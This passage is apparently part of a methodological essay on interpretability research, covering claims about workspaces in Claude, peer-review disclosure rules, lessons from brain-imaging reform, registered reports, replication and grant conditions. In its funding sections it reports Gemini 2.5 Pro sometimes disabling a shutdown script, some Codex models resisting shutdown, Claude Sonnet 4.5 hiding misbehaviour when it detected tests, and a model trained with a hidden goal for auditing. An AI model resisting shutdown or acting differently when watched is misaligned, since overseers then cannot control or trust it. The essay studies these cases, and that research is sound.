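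Substitution could still threaten a stronger claim, that a system needs a workspace to have access. If researchers found a model that reported, reasoned and controlled its processing as flexibly as Claude but had no shared format for intermediate results, they could conclude that a workspace is unnecessary without inferring anything about experience. But anyone who infers experience from access, as Dehaene and Naccache do, faces the whole dilemma. They can say that access is consciousness, but that is a proposal about what the word means or what experience is, and no experiment on Claude tests it.

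### Open models as substitutes

Hoel suggests that suitable substitutes may already exist. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens directions at every pair of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They found three blocks, which they call the sensory layers (roughly the first third of the network), the workspace layers (a long middle section) and the motor layers (a short final section). Someone at the company Prime Intellect then used Anthropic's published code to make the same comparison in a range of open models. According to Hoel, the three sharp blocks did not appear. He argues that many of these models could stand in for Claude in step 5 because they can hold a conversation much as it does.

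He calls the analysis early and acknowledges that it isn't an exact replication, but other results support it. In Qwen, Nanda found four or five overlapping bands instead of three clean blocks. Gurnee and colleagues themselves note that the change is more gradual in some models, and that examining only some of the layers made it look sharper than it was. So three sharp blocks are probably not a general feature of language models.

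That falls far short of refuting the rest of the paper. Blocks in a diagram are indirect evidence of a workspace, and a model could store and reuse intermediate results in layers that blend gradually into one another. The open models are also imperfect substitutes, because the dilemma requires systems that give the same reports, and theirs only resemble Claude's. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which develops the substitution argument further, concedes that it is unclear how far such "partial substitutions" should count as falsification.

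A better test would repeat the swaps and ablations in the open models that lack clear blocks, using questions each model can answer reliably. If swapping the middle step changed the answers as often as it did in Claude, that would show the blocks don't matter much. If the swaps failed even though the models reasoned equally well, those models would be a counterexample to the claim that flexible reasoning depends on this kind of workspace. Researchers would have to try other ways of finding the intermediate results before drawing that conclusion, since the J-lens might work less well on those models than on Claude.

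## What reviewers should require

Peer reviewers can ask for further tests before a paper's claims spread, and can recommend rejection if the authors don't run them. To choose these tests, reviewers need to know which assumptions a claim depends on, but Lin and Liu found that interpretability papers seldom state their assumptions.

### What papers disclose now

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes. One person coded each paper on four questions.

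| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what justifies it? | None did both. Two made an explicit causal claim without a justification, and eight only implied one |
| Does the main text have a section on the assumptions behind the claim? | None did. Six discussed some assumptions and four discussed none |
| Did the authors run a test that could have shown the claim to be false? | None did. Three partly checked how sensitive their results were |
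| Did the authors treat a good score as proof of a cause, without stating assumptions? | Five did, three partly did and two did not |

The two papers that avoided the last mistake were both written to criticise existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading directions.

Two people then coded 30 papers independently, and neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. But they had only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract doesn't show what sections a paper has, so the coders would probably have found none even if all 30 papers had included one, which means this was not a severe test by Mayo's standard. The evidence that such sections are missing comes from the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected themselves and don't present as representative.

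The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Given how often each coder used each label, they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26.

For the other three questions, kappa was between 0.43 and 0.56. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that treated a good score as proof, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because coders would agree if papers stated their assumptions clearly. The low agreement could equally result from vague coding rules or from abstracts that contain too little information.

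But their recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. A patching result supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, and readers can't judge those assumptions unless researchers state them.

### What conferences and journals ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. It now has 16 questions, and NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without it. Authors must say whether their main claims match their results, including how far the results generalise. They must also say how they chose their settings and what their error bars measure. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that this is typically not grounds for rejection.

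The NeurIPS checklist requires a full list of assumptions only for theoretical results. Researchers who submit a patching study can answer "not applicable", although their claim may depend on assumptions just as much as a theorem does. NeurIPS does encourage authors to discuss strong assumptions under limitations, including what would follow if they failed.

ICML (2026), another large conference, tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses. It also requires position papers, which argue for a view about the field, to describe and answer at least one credible opposing view. ICML's instructions contain no such rule for ordinary papers, although a claim to have found a mechanism needs one at least as much.

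The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the most useful rule for reviewing interpretability papers. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, the main test is whether the evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or weaken their claims. Many interpretability papers report sound measurements but overstate what they show, so weakening the claims would often be enough.

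None of these guidelines mentions random networks, testing on the data that suggested a claim, or words for mental states. A reviewer who already knows about these problems can raise them as questions of soundness, but a reviewer from another area of machine learning may not think to.

### Three proposals for interpretability

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule with five parts. Authors should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and name the strategy that justifies it. In the main text they should list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what result would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu apply the rule to the GPT2-small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. One of its assumptions is that patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant. If that assumption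 failed, the experiments would still support the claim that the patched heads can change the name, but not that the model normally uses them to choose it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a longer series of steps. Authors specify the behaviour they want to explain and the explanations they will consider, then report how much error remains in the best one. They check whether the evidence fits only one explanation, estimate their uncertainty, compare the result with null models and state the scope of the claim. Authors don't have to use the paper's mathematical notation, which is offered as a design tool, but they should be able to say what they chose if a reviewer asks.

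Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work. The most useful practices would become guidelines that users could revise at any time. Software would also record which assumptions and results each claim depends on, and alert people following the claim if any of them proved false.

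| Item | Lin and Liu | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Causal or not, stated in the abstract | Descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic | Left to guidelines that users write |
| Assumptions | A numbered section with evidence for each | Stated as part of the claim's scope | Traced to the specific results behind them |
| Rival explanations | Considered through what happens if an assumption fails | The whole set that fits the evidence | Debated publicly |
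| Null models | Not required | Required | Among the example guidelines |
| Uncertainty | A sensitivity analysis is one option | Required | Left to the guidelines |
| Work after publication | Not covered | Suggested for the future | The main purpose |
| Exploratory work | Exempt if it makes no causal claim | Exempt | Welcome, including partial results |

Lin and Liu's rule is the easiest to enforce, because a reviewer can see at once whether a section is missing. But it covers only causal claims. A team that trained a probe on stories about anxious people and called the resulting direction the model's "anxiety" could avoid the rule by never claiming that it causes anything. The steps in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would cover that case, since the team would have to say how its measurement relates to anxiety. Authors could still choose a narrow question that favours their explanation,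 as the paper acknowledges, but readers would at least see the choice.

Lan and colleagues want their platform to keep replications together with the original papers, a problem the other two proposals don't address. When inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's measurement of neurons, for example, the results appeared separately, so someone reading only the original paper would not know about them. The platform has no users yet, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications will help.

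McCormick offers authors more choice. They can state the assumptions behind a mechanism, run tests that distinguish it from its rivals, or report all the mechanisms that still fit the evidence. This suits researchers who can't run another experiment, because they can still report what their existing experiments leave undecided.

### What brain imaging researchers adopted

Brain imaging researchers have tried similar reforms for longer. Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) published a checklist in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* because papers often left out details needed to repeat or assess a study. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* later checked 100 articles from 2010 and 2011 against an 83-item version. The median article reported 51% of the items. Nearly all described their statistical models, but none gave effect sizes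 for nonsignificant results. Without figures from before 2008, we cannot tell how much the checklist helped.

In 2014 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM) set up a committee, COBIDAS, to write fuller guidelines. The committee revised them in response to feedback and then put them to a vote of the whole field, as OHBM's *Reproducible research* (2016) describes. The guidelines cover everything from experimental design to data sharing. For instance, researchers who search several brain networks for a difference have to account for all the networks they searched.

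These guidelines didn't solve the problem either. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviewed 128 studies and concluded that many had probably used methods they didn't report. Some requirements also take more effort than they are worth for a particular study. *Registered report*, an fMRI study of ageing and memory, followed the guidelines as far as it could but noted that full adherence would have required collecting extra information, such as participants' IQ.

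The requirement to correct for multiple tests had more success, and Yeung's survey found few uncorrected main results by 2017. A reviewer can check this requirement quickly, and the reason for it is easy to explain. A short list of requirements like this is more likely to work for interpretability than an 83-item checklist.

### Registered reports

Some journals also now decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. In this format, called a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the planned method. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and says that more than 300 journals now offer it. Researchers can add exploratory analyses later, but have to keep them separate from the planned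 ones.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap.

Parapsychology provides something close to a dead salmon. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests for them should be significant by chance.

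| Source | Significant results, planned in advance | Significant results, other studies |
|---|---|---|
| *Registered reports*, papers from an early form of the format | 8.4% of 131 | 28.4% of 232 |
| *Study preregistration*, studies from a public registry | 16% of 100 | 46.6% of 204 |

The 8.4% is statistically compatible with 5%, since its confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%, but the 16% is not, since its interval starts at about 9.4%. Preregistration therefore seems to have removed much but not all of the excess. Only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had posted results, and the missing ones might have lowered the figure.

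Researchers can also preregister a study and then ignore the plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a project which found that only 13% of clinical trials reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. Registered reports make this harder because an editor has to approve any change to the plan.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This is some evidence against the concern reviewers may have that registered reports produce dull papers.

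The format needs some adjustment for interpretability. An interpretability researcher could run an experiment in an afternoon and write the plan afterwards, whereas a brain imaging team has to recruit volunteers before it can scan them. To prevent this, reviewers could supply the test texts or ask the researcher to test the prediction on a model that hasn't been released yet. Two rounds of review could also last longer than a model stays current. In 2026, ICML took about three months from its submission deadline to its decisions. Most papers would only need to preregister the one test on which the main claim depends.

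### Sharing data

In 2000 the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began requiring authors to share their brain scans, but it had dropped the rule by 2006. *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging* attributes the difficulties of early data sharing partly to the work of organising such large datasets without a standard format. *The brain imaging data structure* later introduced a common format that works with existing software.

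Sharing data has helped researchers find errors. Eklund and colleagues, for example, tested the cluster corrections on publicly available scans. Interpretability researchers can usually share code and test texts easily. If the model is private, NeurIPS expects authors to give outsiders another way to verify the results, though it doesn't specify what would be enough.

### Questions for each level of claim

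Reviewers need a different question for each of the five levels of claim, and one that applies to them all.

| Claim level | What reviewers should ask | What authors can still report without a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every level | Which data did you use to choose the layer, feature or prompt, and which did you use only to measure the result? | An exploratory finding |
| Presence | How much higher is the score on new texts than the score of a suitable null model? | The score, with no conclusion about what the model learned |
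| Use | Does changing the activations affect the output more than random changes of the same size? | That the information is present |
| Mechanism | Which other mechanisms would produce these results, and what rules them out? | All the mechanisms that remain |
| Mental function | What does the mental word predict that a plain description doesn't, and did you record the prediction first? | The plain description |
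| Experience | What theory connects your measurements to feeling, and what would count against it? | What the state does, with no claim about feeling |

Reviewers need to ask only about the levels that a paper claims, which limits the work for everyone. This matters because reviewers' time is scarce. Su and Su warn in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions to AI conferences are growing much faster than the supply of good reviewers. Answers must also include a number, a named alternative or a description of a test, which are harder to provide as a formality than a "yes" on a checklist.

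Many of the experiments require few resources. Some null models, such as shuffled labels, need very little computing, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. Authors who lack the resources for a more demanding test can follow TMLR's rule and claim less.

### A "worry" direction before and after review

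Consider an invented abstract that makes claims at all five levels:

> We find a worry direction in a language model with 9 billion weights. A linear probe detects worry with 94% accuracy. The direction activates when the model gets a hard question, and strengthening it makes the model hedge its answers and check its work. We trace this behaviour to a circuit of 14 attention heads. Our results show that language models worry about making mistakes, and that steering can relieve their distress.

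A reviewer first asks how the authors chose the layer. They explain that they trained probes at 40 layers on stories about worried and calm characters, then reported the best accuracy on the test stories. The probe at that layer reaches 91% accuracy on new stories.

The control for the claim of presence keeps the model's word vectors but randomises its layers 20 times, with a new probe trained each time. These probes reach 83% to 88% accuracy. The probe on the trained model beats all 20, which gives a p-value of about 0.048, but most of its advantage over guessing comes from the words in the stories.

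The reviewer then asks whether random vectors of the same length have the same effects. Strengthening the worry direction raises the share of hedged answers from 22% to 41%, while random vectors raise it only to 24%. But random vectors make the model check its work almost as often as the worry direction does, so the authors drop the claim that checking is a specific effect of the worry direction.

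They look for rival mechanisms by repeating their search without the original 14 heads. They find 11 other heads that can produce the same increase in hedging. The model might use either set, or both.

Calling the direction "worry" requires a separate test, because it might only track how hard a question is. People worry more about an easy sum on a tax return than about the same sum in a quiz. The researchers therefore record a prediction that the direction will be more active when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the question is easy. They then measure its average activity on four kinds of question.

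| | Nothing depends on the answer | A mistake would be costly |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hard question | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Difficulty raises the activity by 1.2 and the cost of a mistake raises it by only 0.1, so "difficulty" is a better name for what the direction registers in questions. The model might still represent worry somewhere else. Finally, the authors have no theory that connects any of these measurements to feeling, and they remove the remark about distress. The revised abstract reads:

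> We report a direction in a 9-billion-parameter language model that separates stories about worried characters from stories about calm ones. A linear probe labels new stories with 91% accuracy, compared with 83% to 88% when we randomise the model's layers but keep its word vectors. The direction is also more active on hard questions than on easy ones. In a preregistered test, it barely responded to how serious a mistake would be, so we do not call it worry. Strengthening it raises the share of hedged answers from 22% to 41%, compared with 24% for random vectors of the same length. Two non-overlapping sets of attention heads can each produce this effect, and we do not know whether the model normally uses one or both. We tested one model, in English only.

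The second abstract is more useful to an engineer who wants the model to hedge less, because it includes the warning that removing the first 14 heads may not be enough. Researchers may fear that reviewers are more likely to reject it. NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers to reward openness about limitations, but NeurIPS (2026) requires a paper whose main contribution is a negative result to overturn a widely held view. Failing to get the hoped-for result is not enough. TMLR would be a better choice if the paper's main finding were that the direction does not represent worry, because it requires only that some researchers would learn from the work.

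Applying strict questions to early exploration could do harm, because someone who notices that a direction is active on hard questions may not yet know what to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work, and reviewers should too, as long as the authors call it exploratory in both the abstract and the limitations. Cammarata did this when he called his claim about neurons a working hypothesis. The early observations behind the first "worry" abstract could have been published in the same way, but without the sentence beginning "Our results show".

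### Papers that laboratories publish themselves

AI companies can avoid these questions by publishing research on their own websites. Anthropic does this with much of its interpretability work, and the ten papers Lin and Liu coded included two from its site, both about SAEs. Neither stated its assumptions, and both treated good scores as proof of a cause. But a circuit paper accepted by NeurIPS received the same codes on all four questions, so conference review did not prevent these problems in that case. Six of the eight conference and workshop papers did discuss some of their assumptions, but the sample is too small to show that review helped.

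The outside commentaries that Anthropic invited on its global workspace paper were in some ways better than ordinary reviews. They led to new experiments and included a replication attempt by a researcher at a competitor, which few conference reviewers would have time to make. They are also public and signed, so readers can compare the criticisms with the paper.

But Anthropic chose the commentators, and unlike an editor, none of them could block publication or require changes to the paper's claims. Hoel's objection and the comparison with other open models came from people Anthropic had not invited, after the claims had spread. The company's public summary also used bolder language than the paper, and reviewers seldom see such summaries.

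A laboratory could remove some of these weaknesses without giving up control of its website. It could ask an outside editor to choose the commentators, including at least one known critic, and give that editor the public summary as well as the paper. It could publish the first draft next to the final version, with a list of the changes the commentators asked for and the authors refused. For claims about a private model, it could also agree to run a few experiments designed by the commentators and publish the results whatever they were.

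## What funders should require

Funders can set conditions before the first experiment, whereas reviewers usually see a study after it is finished. Funders can also pay other researchers to repeat the work and negotiate for access to private models. They have less influence over research that AI companies pay for themselves, although several of these companies also contribute to grant programmes.

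### What current calls ask for

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project. Its most useful condition was that new tools should outperform methods that don't use a model's weights, such as prompting. It also welcomed one kind of negative result, evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

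The call defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says and what it "internally represents to be true". Researchers therefore need to know what a model represents as true before they can count cases of deception. The belief probes that Herrmann and Levinstein discussed failed on sentences containing "not", so when a probe and an answer disagree, the probe may be wrong. The call does not require applicants to explain how they would tell whether it is.

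The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a broader programme in 2025. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One of the five criteria in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* is innovation, which requires proposals to "go beyond incremental improvements". This criterion counts against anyone who proposes to repeat an experiment.

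| | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | UK AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with simpler methods | Tools should beat methods that don't use the weights | No rule |
| Novelty | Not a separate criterion | One of five criteria |
| Reporting | Interim and final reports, with meetings that are not evaluative | Milestone reports before monthly payments, then a check against the agreed outcomes |
| Failure criteria, preregistration, replication, release of code | No rule | No rule |

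Both funders assess the quality of the method. AISI also gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with an expert, who could have suggested failure criteria. But applicants competing for money have little reason to volunteer such criteria themselves.

### The case for practical tasks

Schmidt Sciences' demand for useful tools resembles a strategy that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up its aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and recommended checking each project against a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that indicates progress towards a goal that matters for safety.

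The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful.

Practical tasks were more informative. The team predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than ordinary probes, but this was largely false. SAEs also worked poorly for removing chosen knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team reduced its work on SAEs but did not conclude that they were useless.

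This is good evidence against relying on reconstruction scores, which could have kept rising whether or not SAEs helped anyone. It is weaker evidence for the whole strategy, because it is one team's account of its own decisions. The team also cites a partial exception, a study in which SAE features detected personal information better, except when the data were only in English.

The team recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did not need to examine its activations, so a funder who insisted on interpretability methods would have paid more for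 the same answer.

### When a useful result has no control

The team's leading example of useful interpretability shows why usefulness isn't enough. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

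The subtraction may have revealed what the model would do outside a test. But if the direction also contained something related to misalignment, the subtraction may have caused the misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely. Both explanations predict the 8%. Researchers could separate them by making the same subtraction in scenarios that the model already treats as real. If the subtraction only removes suspicion, it should have little effect there, but if it causes misbehaviour, it should do so there too.

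Success on a task is convincing when researchers can check the answers. For example, they can test a deception detector on answers they know to be deceptive, even if they don't know what the detector responds to. But a detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score well and still miss more careful lies. In the Sonnet experiment, researchers had no independent record of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, so the result depended on their explanation of what the subtraction did.

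### Questions with no practical task yet

Some basic questions have no obvious application. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if interpretability has to compete with cheaper methods on their own terms, work will survive because it improved a score rather than because it produced understanding. Schmidt Sciences' call excludes research on how to train SAEs unless it also measures the effect on monitoring or steering models.

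The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it. It thinks too many already do, but admits that this is hard to judge. The team also accepts a prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting that a particular intervention will have a particular effect, so researchers can test a claim about a mechanism long before anyone has a use for it. Cammarata's prediction about the intermediate steps in a neuron's development would qualify as a proxy task.

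This answers much of the objection, except in the first stage of a project, when researchers don't yet know enough to predict anything. It also doesn't help with claims about experience, since a model that felt nothing could do just as well on any practical task.

### Failure criteria in the grant agreement

AISI already pays grantees after they report on milestones, so it could easily include failure criteria. For a deception detector, the milestone should be to report the result of the agreed test, which the team can do whether the detector passes or fails. If the milestone were a working detector, a team whose detector failed would have a reason to look for an easier test.

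A failure criterion also needs enough data behind it. Suppose a detector has to catch at least five percentage points more deceptive answers than a language model that only reads the text, with the same rate of false alarms. If the detector catches 80% of n deceptive answers, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 answers and about 2.5 with 1,000. With only 100, the team could blame a narrow failure on chance. The comparison between the two methods has its own margin of error, which the team should calculate before agreeing on the number of answers.

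The evidence that such agreements work is indirect. Registered reports contain far more negative findings than ordinary articles, but their authors know the journal will publish them whatever the results. Grantees may still worry that they will lose their next grant if a test fails. Schmidt Sciences says that signs of progress in its pilot could lead to a much larger investment. The funder could reduce this worry by stating that a well-run test with a negative result counts as progress.

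### Paying for replication

In summer 2026 Second Look Research ran a fellowship, hosted by XLab at the University of Chicago, for repeating AI safety experiments. Roe, who helped supervise it, described the targeted papers as "load-bearing", meaning that other work depends on them.

Lindsey told Claude models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' activations aligned more closely with the word's direction than when Lindsey told them not to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats the experiment and reports the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. The effect was much smaller when the prompt merely mentioned the word. The paper also uses a stricter baseline, comparing the alignment with that of unrelated words instead of with zero.

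The replication confirmed the effect but made its most interesting interpretation less likely. The effect showed no clear trend with model size, even though the smallest models had fewer than a billion weights. The team therefore suspects a simple mechanism that Lindsey had also proposed, in which the instruction marks the words of the sentence as worth attending to, without the model needing to monitor its own thoughts. The argument assumes that such small models can't monitor themselves, and the team says confirming the mechanism would require studying the attention heads. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a separate replication, also found the effect, though it was weaker than in Claude.

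Results on Lindsey's injection experiment are less consistent. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's strict definition, although earlier work had found that the same model sometimes named the injected concept. Differences in prompts, layers or scoring could explain the disagreement. Funders can make such conflicts easier to resolve by requiring the original team to share its settings and comment on the replication plan before the work starts.

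Second Look Research estimates in *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* that running an existing experiment on a new model costs between nothing and $5,000. The highest figure is less than 2% of Schmidt Sciences' smallest grant. But the estimate is for papers whose code already works, mostly because the organisation has replicated them before. A first replication takes more work, and the fellows found that writing up the results could take longer than the programming.

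Commenters on the post point out that newer models may have been trained on the original paper and recognise the experiment. Replicators can avoid this by writing new prompts and keeping them private, which adds to the cost.

Researchers also have little incentive to publish replications. In *Where are the AI safety replications*, one researcher describes repeating parts of a well-known experiment in three hours on the day the paper came out, then sharing the result only on Twitter. Funders could pay for writing up a replication as well as running it, and put the money in a separate budget so that the original team can't spend it on new work.

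### Open weights, code and access

Both replications of the "think about" experiment used open models and showed that the effect exists outside Claude. Outside researchers can't read Claude's activations, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had measured the effect correctly in Claude.

Schmidt Sciences and AISI offer grantees credits for using companies' models. The credits normally let researchers send prompts and read replies, which is enough for many behavioural experiments but not for probing or patching. AISI could ask for more access, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft support its Alignment Project. For example, a company could run an outside team's code on a private model and return the measurements without releasing the weights.

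Even researchers at a rival laboratory may need this kind of access. After the DeepMind team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified instructions. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate the cause because those models are closed.

Companies can also release an open substitute. Anthropic tested auditing methods by giving a model a hidden goal and asking teams of researchers to find it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source version of that model, so outsiders can try the task. The DeepMind team considers the original exercise a good test of understanding but notes that researchers could find the goal by searching the dataset they received, which included some obviously suspicious training documents. Outsiders could repeat the exercise without the dataset to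 see which methods still work.

To repeat an experiment, other researchers need code they can run as well as open weights. Second Look Research found incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code. A funder could hold back the last payment until someone outside the team has used the released code to reproduce the main result.

### Adversarial collaboration

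In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. The best-known example in consciousness research is the Cogitate Consortium's 256-person test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Supporters of both theories approved the predictions, while researchers committed to neither ran the experiment.

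The consortium showed people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It measured brain activity with fMRI in some people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in others, and with electrodes in the brain in a third group, who had them as part of treatment for epilepsy. The researchers preregistered the predictions.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
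|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | The back of the brain, with no gain from adding the front | The front as well | The type of image was decodable in both, but its orientation only at the back |
| When is the activity present? | For as long as the image is visible | In bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some areas at the back tracked the duration, and the second burst was mostly missing |
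| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and back, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory made at least one correct prediction and one that failed. Because the theories' supporters had approved the predictions, they couldn't easily say that critics had misunderstood them. They could still question the measurements, since the electrodes, which doctors had placed for medical reasons, covered the relevant areas unevenly. Neither side abandoned its theory, and the first results did not prevent the open letter against integrated information theory. The project took about seven years from the first planning workshop to publication.

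A funder could ask Anthropic's emotion researchers and Peiris, who thinks their vectors track situations, to agree on cases where the two accounts differ, such as a chess puzzle with only one legal move. Each side would record its prediction for the "desperate" vector, and a third team would then measure the vector's activity. This could go much faster than similar research on human brains because it doesn't need volunteers or scanners.

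Paying researchers who disagree to run an experiment together would help less with claims about experience, because they can disagree about whether access is consciousness and still agree on every measurement. Before funding such an experiment, a funder should ask which result would change either side's mind.

### Conditions for two kinds of grant

If a funder imposes the same conditions on exploratory and confirmatory research, it will either discourage exploration or let weak tests pass as confirmation.

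| Condition | Exploratory grant | Confirmatory grant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A question, and the models the team will study | A claim, its level and the best rival explanation |
| Stopping or failing | Dates for deciding whether to continue | A result that would count against the claim |
| Data | Set some aside for later tests | Use data that played no part in forming the claim |
| Controls | Cheap checks, such as shuffled labels | A suitable null model and the best simple method |
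| Replication | Release the code and list failed attempts | Pay an independent team from a separate budget |
| Access | Use open models where possible | Use open weights, or get the company's agreement to run outsiders' tests |
| Payment | For the work and an honest record of it | For running the agreed test, whatever the result |

The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is promising, and advises researchers who still have no proxy task at the end of the agreed period to extend it only once. That may suit a company with plenty of computing power, but a university group learning a new method needs longer. A funder could ask such a group for a decision every three months and let it change its question without reapplying.

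A funder could pay for many small exploratory studies, then invite proposals to test the most important claims that come out of them. Other teams should be able to apply for the testing grants, because the people who found an effect may not be the best ones to look for its weaknesses.

Funders can apply the same conditions to research on digital minds, for which Longview Philanthropy and two other funders offered fellowships and grants in 2025. A funder could give a team studying distress in a language model a confirmatory grant to test whether a "distress" direction predicts specific behaviour better than a direction for difficulty. Unless the team has a theory that links that behaviour to feeling, the grant agreement should state that the experiment will not test whether the model suffers.
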